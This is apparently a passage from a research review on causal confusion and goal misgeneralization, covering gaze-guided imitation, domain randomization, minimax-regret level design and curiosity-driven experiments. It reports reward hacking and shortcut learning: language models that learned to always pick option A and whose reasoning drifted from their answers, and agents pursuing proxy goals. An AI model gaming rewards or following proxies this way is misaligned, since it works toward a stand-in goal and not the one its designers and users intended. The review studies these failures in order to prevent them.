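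**The true causes must be among the recorded features.** If the expert reacted to a sound that wasn't recorded, no subset of those features will include it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) therefore separates causal confusion, where the misleading features are visible, from imitation with hidden variables, which has its own methods.

**At least one candidate policy has to reach states where the candidate causes differ.** In MountainCar, a policy can change the previous action just by acting. In the CoinRun training levels, no action moves the coin, so neither trial runs nor expert queries could distinguish the coin from the right-hand end until someone altered the levels.

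**The causes of an expert's action aren't necessarily the causes of reward.** In MountainCar the penalty stops when the car reaches the flag, so position is the direct cause of reward. The method correctly selects velocity too, because it identifies the inputs a policy should use. Its selection can include features that don't directly cause reward and omit direct causes that never change which action the policy should take. Trial runs have the same problem even though they measure reward, because they test which inputs help a policy that imitates the expert earn more.

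Trial runs need to be scored by the true return. If the scores come from a faulty reward model, the method will select whichever features help a policy exploit the fault. With the reward model that gave higher scores to a spoon behind the patient's head, the best-scoring candidate could be the worst one for the patient. Expert queries don't have this problem, but they rely on the expert's judgment being correct.

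### Is it a causal problem at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis. They point out that nothing is hidden in these tasks, so P(A | do(X)) = P(A | X), and a learner with unlimited data covering every situation would find the right policy just by copying the expert. They attribute the problem to *covariate shift*, in which the learner's own mistakes take it into states the expert rarely visited, where it makes more mistakes. If the learner errs with probability ε on the expert's states, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. DAgger reduces this to about Tε when the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bounds are 10 and 0.1.

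They also found that plain copying can work well on the standard versions of the same tasks. Trained on 25 expert runs, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper against 3,554. They then repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from copying, and got reasonable performance with stronger optimization and different types of model. This suggests that the earlier poor results came partly from how the networks were trained.

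In both accounts, the learner relies on a feature that its own actions disturb. They differ mainly on the remedy. If the expert visits every state at least occasionally, Spencer and colleagues can correct the shift with a simulator and the existing recordings, by giving more weight to states the learner visits more often than the expert does. If the expert never visits some of those states, they agree that the learner needs repeated access to the expert. They also accept that the queries of de Haan and colleagues can be much more efficient than DAgger's. Their critique is a good reason to try better training and broader data before running experiments, but it doesn't help when the cause and the correlate always vary together in the recordings.

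### Cheaper information from people

Expert queries require an expert to answer questions after the demonstrations. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 instead record where experts look while demonstrating the task. As *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) notes, this requires no additional interaction with the expert. Some gaze methods penalize the network for attending to parts of the image the expert didn't look at, some crop or filter the image, and some train the network to predict gaze and actions together.

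Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use a penalty. They turn the gaze points from neighboring frames into a soft mask over the image and train with

loss = error in copying actions + λ × squared difference between the network's activation map and the gaze mask

The activation map shows which parts of the image activate the network most, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network doesn't need gaze data after training. The theoretical argument assumes that changing an irrelevant feature doesn't change where the expert looks, although Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that irrelevant things can distract even experts.

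They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and repeated the test with the previous action shown on screen. On these altered games, their method beat plain copying by an average of 27.1%, compared with 17.9% for the best earlier method they tried. On the unaltered games, their method's gain was 13.0%. We would expect a larger gain on the altered games if gaze helps the network ignore the misleading symbol. In two games where they varied the amount of gaze data, using only 20% of it still gave reasonable results.

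They argue that querying the expert at every time step would be too expensive. That is a fair objection to heavy use of DAgger, but de Haan and colleagues query the expert only about the most disputed states. Neither this project nor the later ones below directly compare their methods with those queries or with trial runs. Two Atari games appear in both sets of experiments, allowing a very rough comparison. In Enduro, gaze recovered about 57% of the loss caused by the symbol, similar to the half that trial runs recovered. In UpNDown, gaze recovered almost nothing (4,274 points against 4,270 for plain copying, and 5,662 without the symbol), whereas trial runs more than made up the loss. The experts, networks and scoring all differed, so this is weak evidence about which method is better.

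Gaze also differs from an intervention because it records what the expert looked at while everything varied as usual, without anyone changing a feature to see whether the expert's action changes. People can glance at things that don't affect their decision and react to things at the edge of their vision. Gaze also can't show which moment mattered. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method isn't designed for learners that infer the previous action from a series of frames and copy it, which was the problem in the driving results with the car's recent path.

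*AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. The model works out the task from sample frames and picks the objects it judges relevant to the recorded action. In simulated driving, the method scored 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, against 47.8 and 12.2 for plain copying. It also beat the best gaze-based method by about 2 points on each, but its own scores had standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8, so this doesn't show that the model's choices are better than human gaze. The results were more striking on a real robot arm with distracting objects in the background. The method lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts and pulled a pot in 6 of 10, compared with 1 and 0 for plain copying.

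A larger robot study, *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage for real gaze, though over a simpler substitute. It collected 12,000 demonstrations with eye tracking. On six tasks, the success rate was 59.5% without gaze, 67.2% with gaze estimated by a general-purpose program and 73.5% with real gaze. Making the penalty too strong lowered success to 38.0%, so gaze works better as a loose guide than as a strict rule. Over all 18 tasks, gaze raised success by 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 points in scenes with moved objects or new distractors. One might expect a clearly larger gain in the altered scenes if gaze helped mainly by getting the robot to ignore misleading correlates. It may instead help mostly by showing the robot where small objects are.

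Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, run experiments without involving people. They blur part of an image, or mask a whole camera view, and measure how much a trained policy's error in predicting the recorded action rises. They then train the policy to attend to the regions where the error rose most. On four precise assembly tasks, this raised the success rate from 77.0% to 91.5%.

This method intervenes on the policy's input, so it shows what the policy relies on, not what the expert responded to. If a driving policy has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on, blurring the light increases its error, and the method marks the light as important. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the initial policy's biases can persist and that their scores measure relevance, not causal effects in the physical world. When they scattered extra LEGO bricks around the target in one task, their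 method succeeded 15 times out of 20, compared with 13 for the original policy. Under a strong lamp, both succeeded 11 times.

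## Randomizing the environment so that cause and correlate come apart

The agent in CoinRun can't move the coin, but whoever controls the level generator can. If the generator places the coin at random in some training levels, going right no longer guarantees a reward there, and ordinary training starts to favor going to the coin. This doesn't require an expert to question or a set of candidate policies to compare. In *domain randomization*, an agent trains on levels drawn from a fixed distribution in which chosen features vary at random. The designer has to decide which features to vary and in how many levels.

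### How much randomization the first experiments needed

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. Random placement in 2% of levels made the agents far less likely to run past the coin in testing, and more randomization helped further. Their agents normally trained on 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels. The researchers counted agents that died or got stuck separately from those that reached the end of the level without the coin, because only the second group had shown that it could finish a level while pursuing the wrong thing.

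*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication that made a small change to every level instead of large changes to a few. An agent that had always found the coin at the far end earned nearly the same reward in testing when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only by bumping into them. But an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level, so training didn't have to cover every position that came up in testing.

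In Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze, agents kept relying on the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. The maze may have needed more variation than CoinRun because a CoinRun character heading right passes near the coin wherever it is, while a mouse heading for the corner may never come near the cheese. Nobody has tested this explanation, but the difference between the two environments is a reason not to treat 2% of levels, or 20% of positions, as a general rule.

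### Why a few altered levels may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a condition under which training can still end with the wrong goal. They scale returns to run from 0 to 1 and call a level *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. Their first theorem uses three more quantities:

- α is the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing.
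- β is the same share in deployment.
- ε is the optimization slack. Training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

According to the theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may end with a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but whose true return there is more than βC below the best possible.

Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8. Take a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere and loses more than 0.8 of the available reward in each distinguishing level. Only 1% of training levels are distinguishing, so its average loss in training is at most 0.01, as explained earlier. This is within the slack of 0.02, so training may stop there. In deployment, 90% of levels are distinguishing, so the policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the available reward on average.

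The same arithmetic shows roughly how much randomization is enough. If a policy's average loss in training is at most ε, its average loss in the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.01, this bound is 2, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1. With the same ε, the bound is 0.2 for α = 0.1 and 0.04 for α = 0.5. The designer can tighten the bound by altering more levels or by training longer to reduce ε. The bound applies only to the average loss, so the agent may still fail badly for a few positions of the coin.

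If α is zero, longer training doesn't help. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that in this case even an agent that is exactly optimal in training may capably pursue the wrong goal in a situation where the two goals diverge.

### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Rare levels have little influence on an average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an objective that ignores how common a level is. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

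G(π; θ) = (best possible return in θ) − (return of π in θ)

*Minimax regret* training aims to minimize the policy's largest regret over all the levels the generator can produce. They prove in their second theorem that a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true return under any distribution of those levels.

The proof assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Some policy is then optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε in any mixture of levels. In the example above, this would limit the shortfall in deployment to 0.02, whereas ordinary training allowed a shortfall above 0.72. Conversely, a policy can be within ε of the best return under every distribution only if it approximately minimizes worst-case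 regret.

The guarantee weakens if the search for bad levels is imperfect. If the search always gets within 0.05 of the worst regret, the bound in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

The minimax regret guarantee can weaken much more if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose that in some levels the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the mouse can open only one. Every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 0.5 in these levels. A policy that also loses 0.5 in levels where the cheese is in plain view still satisfies the minimax criterion, because doing better in the easy levels wouldn't reduce the maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement from earlier work that keeps reducing regret in the other levels once the worst case can't improve.

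Training on the levels where the agent earns the least, instead of those where its regret is highest, can select levels that are unsolvable. If walls completely surround the cheese, every policy earns zero and the agent learns nothing. Its regret is also zero, so a search for high regret would not select that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had their algorithms select levels for low return. In one task, about 80% of the selected levels were unsolvable for most of the training mixtures they tried, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents then performed poorly even in ordinary levels.

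### The adversary as an automatic experimenter

Finding the true worst case would usually require checking too many levels, so a second program, called the *adversary*, searches for levels with high estimated regret while the agent trains. This is a form of *unsupervised environment design*, in which one program chooses levels for another to learn from. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomization as the special case in which the program choosing levels gives them all the same score and so picks at random.

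Suppose a mouse has learned to go to the corner. When the adversary tries a level with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse misses it and the regret is close to 1. The adversary stores that level and presents it again, along with others like it. Going to the corner now earns much less on average, so training pushes the mouse toward the cheese. As the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret on those levels falls, and the adversary replaces them with others.

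Each level with the cheese in a new place is an intervention on the cheese's position, and the adversary repeats the interventions that the agent handles badly, without needing a hypothesis about corners. These automatic experiments improve the policy but don't identify the causes of reward. The adversary's stored levels would also be a poor sample for estimating how much a feature matters, because it selects levels where the agent fails.

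Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Domain randomization** draws a new batch of levels from the fixed training distribution in every round.
- **Robust prioritized level replay** (PLR) stores 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels and stores those with the highest estimated regret, and in others it trains the agent on stored levels. It can only replay levels that the generator has already produced.
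- **ACCEL**, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same but also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these edits could make new versions of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

PLR and ACCEL both need an estimate of regret, which depends on the best possible return in each level. One estimator used the highest return any version of the agent had achieved in that level. The other calculated the best possible return exactly by solving the maze, which is rarely possible in realistic tasks.

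### Results in three mazes

The experiments used three tasks on a 13 × 13 grid. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Nearly all the test levels were distinguishing.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
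| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, agents trained by domain randomization still did well in ordinary levels, but in the distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or collected too many keys. They had therefore learned the wrong goal rather than simply failed to learn the maze.

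The regret-based methods generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the least robust overall. The adversaries usually chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, which supports the explanation that these methods work by making rare evidence more frequent in training.

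The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The estimator works only if the agent has done well in a level at least once, which is unlikely to happen by luck when there are few chests. Suppose the best possible return in a distinguishing level is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 there and earns 1 now. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the true regret is 2. An ordinary level where the agent once earned 3 and now earns 2 has an estimated regret of 1, so the adversary prioritizes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL made this worse by multiplying the levels it prioritized.

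The regret-based methods used more computation than domain randomization, but this doesn't seem to fully explain their better results. Their runs took about twice as long in the two cheese tasks (80 minutes against 40) because the adversary has to try out levels that the agent doesn't train on. Training domain randomization for longer helped only to a limited extent. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped producing agents with the wrong goal as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

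The required share also depends on how prominent the proxy is. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input showed the dish's position in six separate grids and the cheese's position in only one. When both appeared once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with small shares. Adding more copies of the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This fits the earlier finding that networks rely too heavily on features that are easy to extract, and it means no single percentage will be enough for every task.

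The exact-regret results show what a better estimator could achieve, and researchers are working on one. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels. Their replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage, finds such levels more reliably. They also give the level generator more frequent feedback while it builds a level. Together, the two changes consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger environments. They aim to improve general performance, so Keys and Chests would be a useful further test.

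Another approach scores levels by *learnability*, favoring those that the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. This doesn't require estimating the best possible return, but it might miss the most important levels. If a mouse heading for the corner never reaches the cheese, the level looks impossible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for learning the wrong goal.

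*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes, as future work, extending minimax regret to uncertainty about how strongly a proxy reward correlates with the true reward. The adversary would then vary the assumed correlation instead of the maze.

### Randomizing from the start or afterward

Language models can learn a shortcut much like "go right". In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice math problems. In one version the correct answer was always option A, and in the other they shuffled the options. Every reward was correct in both versions, but in the first a model could earn full reward by always choosing A.

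They then tested the models on 135 new problems with shuffled options. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got about 67% right after shuffled training. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Some larger models in the same family kept their accuracy after the same unshuffled training, so a perfect correlation makes the shortcut possible but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it.

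The models' written reasoning shows that many hadn't forgotten the math. Qwen2.5-3B often reasoned its way to the right number and then chose the wrong option. This happened on about 66% of problems according to a language model that judged the reasoning, and on 19% according to a stricter automatic check of the final number. Both rates were far higher than after shuffled training.

Mishra and colleagues also tried to repair the affected models with 200 more training steps on shuffled problems. Some recovered well, including Qwen2.5-3B, in which the mismatch between reasoning and answer nearly disappeared. But on 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. Randomizing from the start therefore seems safer than starting later, although 200 steps is a short repair and 50 questions is a small test. Mishra and colleagues compared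 only a fixed position with full shuffling, so their results don't show whether shuffling 2% of the problems would have been enough.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offer indirect evidence that it matters when randomization is introduced. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. Preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the new target didn't have. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a black cross should care mostly about crosses and relatively little about black. A designer who adds randomization late may face the same problem, because the agent already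 has a preference that still earns reward in most levels. This is an inference, since Brown and Young changed the target rather than randomizing a feature.

Moving a cue after training can also expose a shortcut the agent has learned. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions with web search and math questions with a Python interpreter. During training, the factual questions came with an irrelevant pair of text tags. When the experimenters attached those tags to a math question, the agent called the search tool, even though the problem required running code.

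### Moving the coin without giving rewards

Domain randomization needs levels in which the coin has moved and a reward that is correct in those levels. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, claim to solve the CoinRun problem without being given that reward. After ordinary training with the coin at the right-hand end, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and received no reward. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin function, and the agent trained with it for another 100,000 steps.

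They tested the results on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, with the person's choice | 71.7% |

The improvement is modest, and "without new reward information" needs qualification because the person's choice, though only one bit, is information about the reward. That bit distinguishes the two hypotheses that the training levels could not separate. The version without it tried to satisfy both hypotheses rather than find out which was true. This is a sensible hedge when the two goals are compatible, but it would work less well if pursuing one ruled out the other.

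ACE also still needs altered levels, because it couldn't produce the coin as a separate goal without examples of coins away from the wall, but nobody has to label those levels with rewards. Armstrong and colleagues don't report a result under the same scoring for an agent trained with rewards on randomly placed coins, and their scoring differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, so it isn't clear how 71.7% compares with the result of randomizing the coin's position in 2% of the training levels.

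### Features that nobody thinks to vary

The main objection to all these methods is that a designer can randomize only the features that the generator can change, and will usually vary only those that seem relevant. The minimax regret guarantee has the same limit, because it covers only levels in the adversary's search space.

Another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how easy it is to miss a feature when randomizing an environment. Their agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so location could not serve as a proxy. But the line was always yellow, so its color and shape predicted reward equally well. When the agents could choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way.

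It would be hard to predict which feature an agent will prefer in such a case. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than color, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem. The two groups used different objects and images, but their conflicting results suggest that a designer shouldn't leave a feature fixed and assume the network will ignore it.

Even "go right" in CoinRun turned out to combine two proxies, moving right and reaching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated them by letting the character run through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values near the wall, before the character passed through. Moving only the coin would have shown that the agent ignored it, but not which of these proxies had replaced it.

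Shah and colleagues describe a case of misgeneralization from an experiment that was not designed to test for it. An agent had to visit colored spheres in a particular order and could learn the order by following a partner. In training, the partners always knew the right order. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The agent's developers suggested training with a wider range of partners, which is easy to do once someone has considered that a partner might be unreliable.

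Real environments contain many more features that stay fixed throughout training. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a pandemic or a major war as examples. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before a pandemic, that learns to book restaurants when its user wants to see friends. Even if training randomized the restaurants, dates and guests, the assistant would not learn what to do when meeting in person becomes dangerous.

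The objection is serious, but a designer doesn't have to name every proxy in advance. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. In 25-step training episodes, monsters were almost always present, and the agent learned to value shields too highly. When tested in 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. A designer could have chosen longer episodes just to add variety, without suspecting that shields were a problem.

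Automated editing can help in the same way, if it can change enough of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits change the feature that separated the goals, such as the position of the cheese. This prevented misgeneralization even when the original training distribution contained no levels that distinguished the goals. The designer had to make the cheese movable, but didn't have to know that the corner was a proxy. If the generator always drew the cheese in yellow, the agent could still learn to pursue anything yellow.

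## Agents rewarded for running their own experiments

An agent could also look for informative situations itself, without a designer or an adversary moving the cheese. Ordinary training gives it little reason to do so, because an agent that earns the full reward by going right gains nothing by finding out why this works. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) points out that a reinforcement learning agent may learn about its environment, but only to earn more reward later, whereas causal learning aims at an accurate picture of the world.

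An *intrinsic reward* changes this because the agent receives it for what it learns, separately from the reward for its task. Researchers use "curiosity" for two different kinds of intrinsic reward. With one, the agent looks for actions whose outcomes are so simple that they probably have a single cause, which helps it discover hidden properties such as an object's weight. With the other, it looks for actions that could prove its current causal graph wrong.

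### Looking for simple outcomes

If a robot pushes a block and it doesn't move, the robot can't tell from the push alone whether the block is heavy or the floor is rough. If the robot lifts the block instead, friction with the floor no longer matters, so the result depends on the weight. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021) designed an intrinsic reward that leads an agent to discover such experiments on its own.

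The agent tries the same sequence of actions in many environments, which differ in properties such as the block's weight, and records what happens in each. It looks for the sequence that minimizes a *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down the outcomes with the help of a model:

a* = argmin over a of [L(M) + L(O | M)]

Here a is the action sequence, O is the set of outcomes, L(M) is the length of the model M, and L(O | M) is the length of the details that the model leaves out. Sontakke and colleagues fix M in advance as a two-cluster model, so L(M) is constant and the intrinsic reward is −L(O | M). They assume that the causes work independently and that each adds information to the outcome, so an outcome with fewer causes should take fewer bits to describe.

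In practice, they replace the description length with a score for how neatly the outcomes fall into two groups:

score = smallest distance between the groups − largest distance within group 1 − largest distance within group 2

The distances compare the block's whole path over six control steps, but this example uses single numbers for simplicity. Suppose five blocks rise by 10, 9, 9, 1 and 0 cm when the robot tries to lift them. The best split puts 10, 9 and 9 in one group and 1 and 0 in the other. The closest blocks from different groups differ by 8, and the largest difference within each group is 1, so the score is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. When the robot pushes the same blocks, they slide 10, 8, 5, 3 and 1 cm, because weight and friction both affect how far they slide. The best split puts 10 and 8 in one group and scores 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, so the agent prefers lifting.

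Once an experiment has divided the environments in two, the agent looks for a new experiment within each half. If it has sorted the blocks by weight, it experiments on the light ones alone, where it may find an action that sorts them by size, and then experiments on the heavy ones. The splits form a tree, and each level should correspond to one property. Three properties take up to 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 experiments and ten take up to 1,023. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth.

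They tested the method on a simulated robot with three fingers. They used 5 environments when only the block's mass varied (from 0.1 to 0.5 kg), 30 when size varied too, and 60 when the block could also be a cube or a sphere. The robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to sort them by mass, in some runs using a wall for support. To distinguish spheres from cubes, it pushed them gently so that the spheres rolled. The experiments it found depended on what it could observe. When it received only the block's height, it learned to lift, and when it received only the block's position along one horizontal axis, it learned to push.

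The robot learned these behaviors with about 2.5 times less data than a standard planner needed to learn similar ones from an external reward. Knowing the hidden properties also helped with later tasks. Sontakke and colleagues trained agents to place and orient blocks of up to 0.5 kg, then tested them on blocks of 0.7 and 0.75 kg. Agents given the learned categories as an extra input clearly outperformed agents trained in the same environments without them, and the gap grew when the blocks varied in size as well as mass.

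Training an agent on the curiosity reward and the task reward at the same time worked poorly. The curiosity reward was higher for actions that lifted some of the blocks and left the rest on the floor, but the task was to lift all of them. Learning the experiments first and then adapting them to the task worked better.

Lifting a block isn't an intervention on its weight by the definition used earlier, because the weight stays the same. The experimenters varied the weights when they set up the environments, and the agent learned how to measure them. Sontakke and colleagues recognize that an agent can't hold a block's mass constant as a scientist would, and can only select environments it believes to be alike.

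The assumption that simple outcomes have few causes can also fail. If a block slides off a ramp only when it is both heavy and smooth, two properties determine the outcome, but the outcomes still form two neat groups. The experiment would score just as high as one that isolates a single property.

Causal curiosity finds causes of how things move, not causes of reward, and this is its main limit for the present question. Sontakke and colleagues define a causal factor as something that changes the sequence of observations when its value changes, and those observations don't include reward. A designer could add reward to the observations, and the agent would then look for actions that earn a high reward in some environments and a low one in others. But every successful run in the CoinRun training levels earns 10, so the rewards would form one group instead of two until someone varied the coin's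 position.

### Trying to prove a causal graph wrong

In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) reward an agent for finding data that its causal graph can't explain. The graph's variables are hand-designed features, such as the number of keys the agent holds, and can include the reward. A linear model predicts each feature at the next time step from all the current features, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights toward zero. Each large weight becomes an arrow in the graph.

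The quality of such a graph depends on the policy that collected the data. Let L_π(G) be the average squared error of graph G when policy π collects the data. Volodin and colleagues define the right graph as the one with the smallest error under the policy that is worst for it:

G* = argmin over G of max over π of L_π(G)

They compare this to the scientific method, in which a causal claim should survive whatever experiment anyone performs.

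An artificial example shows why the choice of policy matters. An agent starts in state A and has two actions, "short" and "long". Choosing "short" takes it directly to state C. Choosing "long" takes it to the first of n intermediate states, and it must choose "long" n more times to reach state B. If it chooses "short" along the way, it goes back to A. Leaving either B or C earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

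The learner must predict the reward from two features, which we can picture as lamps. The green lamp lights in both B and C but fails with probability p. The red lamp always lights in C and never in B. Both lamps are off everywhere else. The red lamp therefore predicts the reward perfectly for an agent that only visits C, but it is useless in B.

A random policy almost never visits B. On each attempt from A, it goes to C with probability 1/2 and reaches B with probability 1/2^(n+1). Otherwise it returns to A and tries again. The probability that an episode ends at B is therefore

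q = (1/2^(n+1)) / (1/2 + 1/2^(n+1)) = 1/(2^n + 1)

For n = 20, this is about one in a million.

We can calculate how much the best linear model relies on each lamp. Volodin and colleagues derive the weight on the green lamp:

w_green = q / (p + q − pq)

If the green lamp fails 10% of the time, its weight under a random policy with n = 20 is about 0.00001, so the model relies almost entirely on the red lamp. If half of the episodes ended at B instead, the green lamp's weight would be 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. The minimax definition favors the green lamp because relying on it gives an average squared error of 0.1 on either route, while relying on the red lamp gives an error of 1 whenever the agent goes to B.

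This example depends on the noise. If the green lamp never failed, p would be zero and the formula would give the lamp a weight of 1 for any q above zero. Volodin and colleagues prove more generally that if exactly one graph perfectly fits the data from every policy, a random policy with unlimited data will find that graph, because it eventually does everything any other policy would do. But with n = 20, a random policy would need about a million episodes for each visit to B.

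The minimax definition is weaker than the definition of a direct cause used so far. Neither lamp causes the reward, since switching on the green lamp by hand would earn nothing. The green lamp is a predictor that stays reliable whatever the agent does. The minimax definition also considers only policies the agent can carry out. In the CoinRun training levels, no such policy could rule out a graph with an arrow from "at the right-hand end" to the reward.

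A related problem arises when the agent can't see the whole state. Volodin and colleagues describe a case in which two actions lead to states that look identical but have different endings. The best prediction of the ending then depends on how often the policy took each action. The minimax graph cautiously gives each ending a probability of 1/2, which doesn't describe how either action works.

### Three rewards for refutation

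Searching through every policy is impractical, so Volodin and colleagues approximate the worst case in rounds. They collect data with a random policy and fit a graph. Then they train the agent on an *intervention reward* designed to expose mistakes in that graph, add the new data to the old and fit the graph again. They tried three intervention rewards:

- **Edge.** The method picks an arrow from feature i to feature j and rewards the agent for making i high and j low, with R = f_i − f_j. If the graph has an arrow from keys to health, the agent earns most by holding keys while its health is low. When the weight on the arrow is negative, the reward is f_i + f_j.
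- **Node.** The method picks one feature and a target value x, such as zero keys, and uses R = −|f_i − x| plus a term that encourages the agent to keep everything else as it was.
- **Loss.** The agent earns the graph's squared prediction error, summed over all features. It doesn't need to target any particular feature or arrow.

The test was a grid world containing food, keys, chests and a button that switched a lamp. The agent's health fell at every step, and the episode ended when it reached zero. Food restored health, and keys and chests worked as they did in the earlier maze. The first version placed everything at random on a small grid. The second used a fixed map where the agent had to pick up a key before the food. The third used random positions on a larger grid, but with the food close to the key and the chest far away.

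In the second and third versions, the agent usually holds a key when it eats, so keys appear to improve its health. The experimenters also sometimes make the agent see food that isn't there, so seeing food is an unreliable sign that its health will rise. Seeing food while holding at least one key is a better sign. To discover that keys don't improve its health, the agent has to open a chest, which uses up its key, and then eat.

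When everything was placed at random on the small grid, a random policy and a policy trained on the ordinary reward both led to the correct graph. In the other versions they very rarely did, and policies trained on the intervention rewards did so more often. The loss reward worked best on the fixed map. The edge and node rewards worked quickly once they targeted the right arrow or feature, but they often targeted the wrong one, and they stopped producing good policies as the number of features grew. Volodin and colleagues therefore didn't test them extensively on the larger grid.

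These results depend on several simplifications. The experimenters supplied the features, including combinations such as "food and at least one key", so the learner only had to choose among sensible candidates. Each histogram of results covers ten runs. The experimenters measured whether the graph was right, not whether the agent received more reward. The agent also gives up some task reward while it experiments.

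The choice of reward also created new loopholes. In one version of the node method, the agent had to keep the averages and variances of the other features close to their previous values. The method failed because the agent found a new way to produce the same statistics. Reusing part of the previous reward worked better. Like sampling by temporal-difference error, the loss reward can draw the agent toward noise that even a better graph could not predict.

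### Learning efficiently but for the wrong reasons

An agent can explore well enough to earn high reward without learning what causes that reward. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* that agents can confuse correlates with causes in online learning, where they collect their own data by acting. Many algorithms, including some with *PAC-MDP* guarantees, do this when they explore too little. Such a guarantee means that, with high probability, the algorithm acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

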